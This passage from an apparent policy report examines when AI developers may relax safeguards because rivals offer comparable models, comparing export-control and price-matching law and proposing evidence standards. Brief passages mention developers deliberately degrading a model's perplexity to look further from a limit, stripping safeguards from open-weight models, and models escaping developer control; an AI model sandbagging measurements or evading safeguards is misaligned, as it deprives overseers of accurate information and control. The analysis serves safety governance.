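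None of these methods can make a rival take part. An open-weight developer doesn't need them, because anyone can test its model. A closed developer might like to prove that its model is powerful, but it has little reason to prove that the model is dangerous and badly protected so that a competitor can relax its own safeguards. The methods seem more useful for agreements in which all developers accept the same limits and want assurance that the others are keeping them.

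### OpenAI's proposed common measure

OpenAI proposed such an agreement in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores as a first step, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, the form OpenAI uses, is the average surprise per token:

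L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ to the second, and so on. A better predictor has a lower score. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the geometric average of the probabilities these models gave to the correct tokens was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively.

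Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. This would reverse the logic of a competitor clause, because each developer would hold back only if the others did too.

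A shared score must be comparable across developers, and raw log-perplexity isn't, because it depends on how each model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 800. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.64 and appears to have passed OpenAI's next window. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this, and several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the difference in tokens wasn't hard.

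The test text is a bigger obstacle. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's scores as measuring how well models predict held-out code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of held-out data. A fair comparison would require every developer to use the same text, but any text OpenAI sent to its rivals would no longer be held out.

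Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. Perplexity measures *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more useful for complicated tasks, so two models with the same perplexity could easily be on opposite sides of a capability threshold.

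In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (range 35% to 75%). If this holds, two years of improvement at fixed perplexity is worth about one year of progress at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov isn't sure whether the result applies to closed models, or whether it would hold if a limit on perplexity pushed developers to put more effort into later training.

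Developers could also manipulate the score. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple. A limit would give developers a reason to do this, since it would make their models appear further from the limit than they were.

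OpenAI expanded on the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass. It was also still undecided who would review that evidence and who could order a pause. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Anthropic prefers to rely on capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative.

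A secure hardware enclave could compute a closed model's perplexity on secret text without a scaffold, repeated attempts or any other elicitation, so developers could verify each other's scores more easily than almost any other measurement of such a model. A verified score would help show whether a rival's pretraining was roughly as advanced as a developer claimed, but the developer would need a separate test to show that the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

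## How do other laws test the claim that a competitor already offers the same thing?

American exporters use the argument that people can already get the same thing elsewhere to escape export controls, and American sellers use a version of it to defend discounts that would otherwise break antitrust law. The two laws require very different proof, but in both cases, as with an AI company's competitor clause, whoever makes the argument gains if it succeeds and usually knows less about the competitor than about itself.

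### Foreign availability

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires licenses to export certain goods, software and technology that could strengthen another country's military. If that country can buy the same thing elsewhere, the requirement costs American companies sales and achieves very little. Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a part of the federal regulations, companies and trade associations can ask the government to lift a control for this reason. They succeed only if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the item meets four conditions:

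- It is *available in fact*, meaning that the country makes it or can get it from a third country.
- It comes from a *foreign source*, someone outside US jurisdiction.
- Foreign suppliers have it in *sufficient quantity* to make the American control ineffective. For countries such as China and Russia, that means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- It is of *comparable quality*. It must have the characteristics that the American control list specifies. It must also resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

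BIS ordinarily treats an item as unavailable if a friendly country can get it only under a comparable license from a government that cooperates on export controls. OpenAI's clause similarly applies only to rivals without comparable safeguards.

Applicants can submit catalogs, manuals, photographs, sales receipts and sworn eyewitness accounts. To show quality, they can offer a sample of the foreign item, a statement from someone who uses it or a comparison by an independent laboratory. BIS warns that one piece of evidence is rarely enough to establish even one of the four conditions. By these standards, the test scores that an AI developer publishes at launch are worth submitting, as a product brochure would be, but someone still has to examine the model.

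BIS also gathers its own evidence, including from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Once BIS opens an assessment at an applicant's request, the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide and five months to notify the applicant and submit a notice for publication. The applicant can appeal if it loses.

Even if the applicant wins, the President can keep the control in place on national security grounds. The government must then negotiate with the supplying country to cut off the foreign source. This override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more months. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the control.

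A company can also ask BIS to license one particular sale instead of lifting the control for everyone. The regulations guard against many small approvals adding up to a large one. The Secretary will not approve a sale that would itself make the control ineffective, and companies aren't supposed to use the procedure to supply a country bit by bit. OpenAI's condition on overall risk has no such protection.

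### A visit to a Chinese factory

In July 2014, the trade association SEMI told BIS that China was already making a type of machine that American companies needed a license to sell there. The machines use plasma to etch circuit patterns into silicon wafers for chips used in radars, satellites and ordinary electronics. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened the case on September 8 and defined the machines by physical measurements, covering those designed for features of 65 nanometers or less with no more than 10% variation across a wafer.

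According to the Federal Register (2015), BIS consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a company in China that made such machines and a chip factory there that used a Chinese one. The factory visit mattered because a machine can meet its specifications and still be useless on a production line. In February 2015, the Commerce Department announced that the equipment was available to China in sufficient quantity and comparable quality.

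The United States had agreed on the control with 40 other countries in a group called the Wassenaar Arrangement, so BIS prepared a proposal for the group to drop it. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines, and related software and technology, eligible for an exception that lets exporters supply civilian users without a license.

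That rule took effect on May 21, about ten months after SEMI's request. Most estimates put open-weight AI models less than ten months behind closed ones, so an AI assessment that took as long might finish only after the applicant had built a stronger model and the comparison was out of date.

The procedure also seems to get little use. BIS's page on the program, *Office of Technology Evaluation*, lists notices from this case only.

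### A control tied to open-weight models

In January 2025, BIS applied similar reasoning to AI without requiring an application. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. One of its concerns was that such models could help non-experts design and produce chemical or biological weapons, which is close to what developers' own thresholds describe.

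The AI Diffusion Rule did not cover open-weight models, because US export controls don't apply to published technology. But controlling a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore tied the control to the strongest open-weight model, measured by the number of mathematical operations used in training. Closed models below 10^26 operations were exempt, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable, so that it would rise with any open-weight model that passed 10^26 operations.

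A company might also train an open-weight model further and keep the new version private. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that the rule covered such a model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations to train, for example, a company could add up to 10^26 without a license. If it had taken only 6 × 10^25, 25% would be 1.5 × 10^25, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 would apply.

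Counting operations avoids most of the arguments about prompts, scaffolds, token budgets and refusals, but the count measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A wasteful developer could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre open-weight model and exempt every closed model below that figure, including much more dangerous ones. Yet an efficiently trained open-weight model that matched the best closed models might exempt none of them. The count is also the same for every kind of harm, so it doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or at hacking. Open-weight developers also may not disclose how much computing they used.

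Nobody found out how the comparison would work in practice, because the Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government abandoned the rule over objections that were mainly about its effects on industry and on relations with allies, so we can learn little from its failure about whether comparing closed models with open ones is a good idea.

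### Matching a rival's price

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 limits when sellers can charge different customers different prices for the same goods if doing so harms competition. A seller can defend a lower price by showing that it acted "in good faith to meet an equally low price of a competitor". The U.S. Supreme Court explained how much the seller has to know in *Federal Trade Commission v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co* (1945).

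When Staley, a corn syrup maker, raised its prices, it let customers order at the old price for another five to ten days, and it gave certain favored customers longer. It defended this by saying that salesmen, brokers and customers had reported that competitors were doing the same. Staley said it had believed these reports, but it hadn't tried to check them and offered no evidence that the people making them were reliable. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, pointed out that buyers naturally try to get the best terms they can.

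The Court ruled against Staley. A seller doesn't have to prove that its price matched a competitor's, but it must show facts that would lead "a reasonable and prudent person" to believe it did, so sincerely believing a convenient rumor isn't enough. A developer that relaxed its safeguards because of a rival's marketing and some press coverage would be in much the same position as Staley.

The case also concerned Staley's ordinary prices, which it had copied from competitors in Chicago. Staley charged every customer the Chicago price plus freight from Chicago, even though it shipped from Decatur. Customers in Decatur therefore paid 18 cents per hundred pounds for freight that Staley never incurred. The Court rejected the argument that a company could break the law because its competitors did. The defense covers "individual competitive situations", in which a seller lowers its own normal price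 to match a particular offer, but Staley had never set a normal price independently.

By this reasoning, a developer could rely on a particular rival model but not on a general belief that its industry is careless. Anthropic's argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 was closer to the general belief. The developer would also need to have decided on its own safeguards beforehand, so that everyone could see what it was giving up.

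### Why sellers can't simply ask each other

The easiest way for Staley to check a rumor about a competitor's price would have been to call the competitor. Makers of gypsum board, which is used for interior walls, later phoned each other to ask what price a competitor was offering a particular customer. When prosecutors accused them of fixing prices, they said they had needed the information for the good-faith defense.

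In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that sellers' calls to check a competitor's prices were not exempt from antitrust law, even if their purpose was to verify a customer's report of a lower offer. Competitors who tell each other their current prices can easily end up keeping prices high. The Court said that a seller needs only a good-faith belief that the lower offer exists, and can usually form one without contacting the competitor. It can ask the customer for documents or consider whether the reported price makes sense given what it knows about the market. The convictions in the case did not stand, for other reasons that included the judge's instructions to the jury about intent.

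The case doesn't forbid AI companies from comparing results on a virology test, because the results aren't prices. Courts usually judge exchanges of other information by their effects on competition. The legal risk is probably greater if two companies discuss unreleased models, launch dates or the cost of running their services, and greater still if they agree to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models, so some cooperation is possible.

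Antitrust law hardly gets in the way of checking an open-weight model, because a developer can download the weights and run its own tests without speaking to the rival. It is more of an obstacle with closed models, for which a developer most needs the rival's help. A neutral tester would reduce the antitrust risk, and if one is available, a developer also has less excuse to rely on its own belief about a rival.

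### Applying these tests to AI

The three approaches deal in different ways with most parts of a claim that a rival's model has made a safeguard pointless.

| Part of the claim | Foreign availability | AI diffusion rule | Matching a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | The item has the listed technical characteristics | Number of training operations | The rival is offering a particular price |
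| **Access** | The country in question can get the item | Anyone can download the weights | The customer in question can get the price |
| **Safeguards** | Supply under comparable controls ordinarily doesn't count | No separate test | The rival's price must be lawful |
| **Comparison** | Comparable quality in sufficient quantity | The closed model took no more training than the strongest open one | The seller may match the price but not beat it |
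| **Duration** | BIS may review its finding if circumstances change | The threshold can move | The defense covers one competitive situation at a time |

Comparable quality is much harder to establish for AI models than for etching machines, because no instrument can measure "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice the way an engineer can measure a 65-nanometer feature. Still, the export regulations use the right test, because they require the foreign item to be alike in whatever matters to the purpose of the control. For a threshold about biological weapons, that would rule out a comparison based on mathematics scores. Maintainability and service life roughly correspond to how reliably a model works through a long operation, and Irregular thought the best closed models were ahead of Kimi K3 in that respect.

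Quantity is easier to establish for an open-weight model, because one published copy can supply everyone who has or can rent the hardware to run it. For the same reason, a developer can't get limited relief by releasing its own weights, whereas an exporter can get a license for a single sale. To keep the relief limited, the developer would have to relax its rules for a closed service instead, perhaps for a small group of users.

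A mistake is also harder to undo if it leads a developer to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't stop people from sharing copies. If BIS wrongly lifts a control, it can't bring back machines already shipped, but it can stop later shipments. In October 2022, it restricted exports of certain chipmaking equipment to China, seven years after relaxing the control on etching machines. A seller that wrongly matches a price can raise it again the following week. A developer that wrongly weakens the filters on its own service can also restore them, though it can't take back answers it has already given.

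Neither law specifies how likely the claim has to be. In the earlier invented example, a developer had to be at least 90% sure before dropping a safeguard, but many people would call a belief reasonable if they were 60% sure of it. A prudent person would presumably want more evidence when more is at stake. The Court has rarely had reason to say how much more, because it developed the standard for discounts on corn syrup.

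A seller also has a reason to check a competitor's offer, because it loses revenue if it matches one that doesn't exist. Staley was careless anyway, probably because it wanted to keep its favored customers. By contrast, a developer that wrongly believes a rival has crossed a threshold saves money on safeguards, while most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Price-discrimination law gives such people little protection. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that meeting a competitor's lawful price in good faith is a complete defense even if it injures competition. That rule may be fair when the result is cheaper goods, but it would be a poor one when the result could be help making pathogens.

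Export control handles this better, since officials have to consider whether the control still protects national security, and the President can keep the control even when the applicant's facts are right. But the reliability of a government finding depends on the officials who make it. BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, and people who suspect CAISI of favoring American companies would have equal reason to suspect a BIS decision that saved those companies money. In the etching case, BIS's visits to China are a good answer to that suspicion, because they gave BIS evidence that didn't come from SEMI.

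OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" the facts looks stricter than the reasonable belief Staley needed, but section 4.3 gives no outside body the power to examine OpenAI's evidence and order it to stop. Staley had to defend its belief before a commission that had that power.

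## What evidence should be required before obligations change?

Researchers have criticized competitor clauses in some detail, but nobody seems to have published a full standard of proof for them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closest. It lists three things a developer would have to establish: that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival protects it less well, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that companies' policies don't explain how to establish any of this, and argue that the practice needs much closer scrutiny before it becomes accepted.

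### Proposals that could fill the gaps

Writers on safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If a developer relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's model, its beliefs about that model become part of its safety case. The developer should therefore have to show that those beliefs are true, rather than leaving critics to disprove them.

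Existing policies also differ in how strong the evidence has to be. According to Williams and colleagues, Google DeepMind dropped its general reservation about competitors in September 2025 but kept a narrower one, which lets it lower the security around a model whose capabilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU Code of Practice, exempts a developer from robust security only if its model is inferior to one that anyone can download. Evidence that the two models are equally capable would therefore be enough under Google DeepMind's wording but not under METR's.

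A developer should have to rule out a meaningful difference between its model and a rival's, because a small test can easily miss one. Suppose the developer's model solves 36 of 60 tasks and the rival's solves 30. The ten-point difference isn't statistically significant, but the results are also consistent with the developer's model being 28 points better. Ruling out a meaningful difference takes far more tasks. Even if the models were equally good, the developer would need about 750 to show that they were within five points of each other.

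OpenAI has stricter rules about who decides when it trains its own models than when it judges a rival's. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026. Another team member has to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior leader who reviews the argument can veto the training run, and auditors need enough access to check the argument. OpenAI could easily apply the same rules to a finding about a rival. The dissenter would be particularly useful there, because the company saves money if the finding is accepted.

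The dissenter and the reviewers would still work for OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR also has a team with inside access at Anthropic. If both companies agreed, METR could compare their safeguards without showing either company the other's secrets. That may be the most practical way to decide whether two closed models have "comparable" protections. But METR depends on the companies for access and could lose it by reaching a verdict they dislike.

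A public body would be more independent. OpenAI argues in its blueprint for a federal framework that democracies are well placed to govern powerful AI because they can provide independent oversight and public accountability. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposals are much more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessments. Most of these methods, definitions and institutions still have to be created.

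Publication is the easiest requirement to meet, but developers don't always meet it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety policies, reports that Anthropic announced a new reporting schedule without mentioning that it had dropped an older rule. That rule required a full assessment when a model's effective training computation had grown fourfold. A developer that relaxes a safeguard should at least name the rival model and version, the safeguard it is changing, the tests it relied on and who ran them. It can give the dangerous details to a government body in confidence.

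The relaxation should also expire. METR's template requires a full reassessment of a developer's most capable public models at least every six months, with some exceptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI with Z.ai, recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. Three months seems a reasonable limit for a competitor clause, because the developer's next model may be well ahead of the rival by then. The relaxation should end sooner if either model changes in a way that undermines the comparison.

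### How sure should a developer be?

None of these proposals gives a number, but the earlier invented example leads to a general rule. Let L be the loss from wrongly relaxing a safeguard, B the loss from wrongly holding firm, and p the probability that the whole claim about the rival is true. Relaxing has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and holding firm has an expected loss of pB. The developer should therefore relax only if

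p > L/(L + B)

The developer has to be more than 90% sure if L is nine times B, and more than 99% sure if L is 99 times B.

Here is how evidence could get a developer to the 90% bar, again with invented numbers. Suppose that an open-weight model is easy to get and its safeguards are easy to remove, so that only its capability and the comparison are in doubt. The developer begins by thinking the claim is 30% likely to be true. Rivals announce parity in 90% of cases where the claim is true, but also in 60% of cases where it is false. An independent test comes out positive in 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, the numbers that remain after each piece of evidence are as follows:

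| Evidence so far | True claims | False claims | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The rival announces parity | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| One independent test is positive | 216 | 42 | 84% |
| A second independent test is positive | 173 | 4 | 98% |

A rival's announcement that its model exceeds the threshold hardly raises confidence that it does, because rivals so often make such announcements when they aren't true. One good test raises confidence far more, but still not to 90%. The initial estimate matters less as evidence accumulates. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance that the model exceeds the threshold would put it at 57% after the first test and 91% after the second.

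The 98% figure assumes that the two tests err independently. If they use the same benchmark and its answers have leaked into the rival's training data, both will overrate the model. Suppose that, after a positive first test, the second is positive 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. A second positive result then raises the probability that the claim is true only from 84% to 89%, and the developer should keep its safeguards. If the second test only repeated the first one's results, it would add no evidence.

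Two tests that share settings can produce the same error. If two testers both cut off the developer's own model after a small number of tokens, they may both underestimate its lead over the rival. A second test adds the most evidence when different people run it with different tasks and a different scaffold. Ten news stories about one announcement therefore count as one piece of evidence, and so does a joint assessment by two government institutes.

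With a closed model, the other parts of the claim are also uncertain. If two good tests make the developer 98% sure about capability and comparison, but it is only 90% sure that the rival's safeguards are as weak as they look, its confidence in both together is about 88%. To raise that figure much, it would need better evidence about the safeguards, because a third capability test would barely help.

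A serious weakness of the rule is that nobody knows L. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty and struggles with harms that are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which checks whether a choice holds up across many plausible futures. In that spirit, a developer that thinks L could be anywhere from 9 to 99 times B should use the 99% bar. It should also settle the range before it has a particular rival in mind, preferably with outsiders involved, because it bears most of B while other people would suffer most of L.

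### Evidence for each part of the claim

A probability for the whole claim can hide a part that nobody has checked. The table gives examples of evidence that would and wouldn't support each of the five parts. These examples are inferred from the testing problems described earlier, not taken from a published standard.

| Part | Would support it | Would not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Repeated successes by independent testers on tasks close to the threshold's wording | Launch-day scores, a general index, or a precautionary declaration |
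| **Access** | A public download, and proof that the people of concern can afford to run it | A model in a laboratory or with approved partners |
| **Safeguards** | A version without refusals that is already in circulation, or an inspection of a closed service's filters and monitoring | One successful jailbreak, or the lack of published information |
| **Comparison** | Tests of both models at full strength on the same harm, precise enough to rule out a meaningful difference | A tie on an easy test, or a weak test of the developer's own model |
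| **Duration** | Published weights, or regular checks of a closed service | One test of a service that the rival can change |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the result. A version without safeguards that is already in circulation is therefore strong evidence, though the developer would still have to confirm that it kept the dangerous ability.

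Even when all five parts are true, relaxing obligations may still increase the danger, because a second unguarded model can reach people the first one didn't. Williams and colleagues add that criminals may get more from two models together than from either alone, which tests of one model at a time would miss.

A better test would measure how much weakening the developer's safeguards adds to what people can already do with the rival's model. One group of testers would attempt the harmful task, or a safe substitute, with only the rival's model. A second group would also have the developer's model with the proposed weaker safeguards. If the second group did clearly better, the developer shouldn't weaken its safeguards, whatever the benchmarks show. Equal results would support the change only if the study was large enough to have detected a worrying difference. The laboratory trial with 153 novices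 would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, so a convincing study in biology would have to be much bigger.

### Does a small relaxation need less proof?

A developer that wants to make a smaller change should face a lower bar of proof if the change reduces the possible harm proportionally more than it reduces the benefit. This is most likely when the developer can limit who is affected and reverse the change. If a smaller change halves both L and B, the bar stays where it was, because only the ratio between them matters. The losses below are again invented.

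| Change | L | B | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off some filters for vetted laboratories and log their use | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Turn off the same filters for everyone | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Publish the weights | 98 | 2 | 98% |

With these numbers, one positive test (84%) would justify turning off the filters for vetted laboratories but not for everyone. Two independent positive tests (97.6%) would justify turning them off for everyone but would fall just short of justifying publication.

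If small changes face a lower bar, a developer could avoid the higher one by splitting a large change into several small ones. Ziosi and colleagues call a similar build-up of risk across the industry a "boiling frog" problem, and the export regulations for foreign availability guard against a version of it. A developer should therefore add up all the relaxations it has made since its safeguards first applied, and meet the standard of proof for the total.

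### Objections to strict proof

The objection that no developer could ever meet such a standard seems too pessimistic for hacking. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, and anyone can download its weights and repeat the test, so a developer might soon be able to prove a claim about a threshold that covers that kind of attack.

The objection has more force in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds no single biological test equivalent to the simulated network attack used for hacking. The novice trial was slow and inconclusive. Developers may therefore have to keep their biological safeguards for years, even if downloadable models do help novices, and legitimate researchers will get some pointless refusals. That is a drawback, but it already counts toward B. Lowering the standard of evidence further would only hide that nobody knows whether the claim is true.

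Some obstacles to proof are easier to remove. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from joint safety testing even when it would clearly be beneficial. Clearer legal permission for such tests would make true claims easier to prove without making false claims more likely to be accepted.

Official testing doesn't have to take long. Two government institutes published preliminary results on Kimi K3 about a week after its launch. Preliminary results may not be enough for a major decision, but waiting for better ones usually does little harm. If B is the loss from keeping an unnecessary safeguard for a year, waiting another month loses about a twelfth of B, or 0.08 units in the 90% example. Turning off the filters for everyone after only one positive test has an expected loss of about 1.5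 units. If the testers miss a deadline, the safeguards should stay in place. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from making the testers' work difficult.

The most serious objection is that requiring strict proof penalizes careful developers, who may fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, largely accept Anthropic's argument that this problem is real. If falling behind would make the world less safe, that harm should be counted in B. Raising B from 1 to 3 while L stays at 9 lowers the bar from 90% to 75%.

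But a developer that wants to count this harm should have to give evidence for it too, because the belief is very convenient for a company. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that safety also has commercial advantages. A careful company may find it easier to attract customers and staff, prepare for future regulation and protect its reputation after an accident. A developer can also reduce the burden of its safeguards without proving anything about rivals, for example by giving vetted researchers more access.

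### Should evidence about rivals count at all?

Under a fixed limit, developers wouldn't need to prove anything about rivals' models and would gain nothing by exaggerating their capabilities. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. That limit applies however badly other manufacturers perform. European transport regulation does compare systems with each other, but it requires a new one to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause uses a less careful rival as the baseline.

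Other baselines don't include rival models, so they don't change when a careless company releases a new one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, recommends asking whether AI models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

The comparison with aviation fits some dangers better than others. An airline that skips maintenance endangers its own passengers, whatever other airlines do. Similarly, if a model might escape its developer's control, each additional poorly guarded model adds its own risk. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Relaxing would then do harm even if the developer were right about its rival, so B would be small or even negative, and no evidence about the rival could justify the change. OpenAI's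 clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where this problem is likely to arise. It should probably cover only misuse.

Misuse is different because someone who is refused by one model can turn to another, so a rule that ignored rivals would sometimes burden a company for almost no benefit. But a company that relaxed its safeguards for this reason could still be liable in court. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues compare it to one of several asbestos mines that exposed the same worker. Some courts would hold every mine responsible, even though the worker would have become ill from the other mines' asbestos alone. A company that had once guarded against a danger would also find it hard to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

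A complete ban on relaxing safeguards might also make companies less honest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses distrust of OpenAI but still welcomes its competitor clause, partly because the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Williams and Freund, however, argue that if Anthropic had kept its old escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Both effects seem plausible. Requiring outsiders to check the evidence would reduce the temptation to make false claims, while still allowing a company to say openly that it wants to lower its safeguards.
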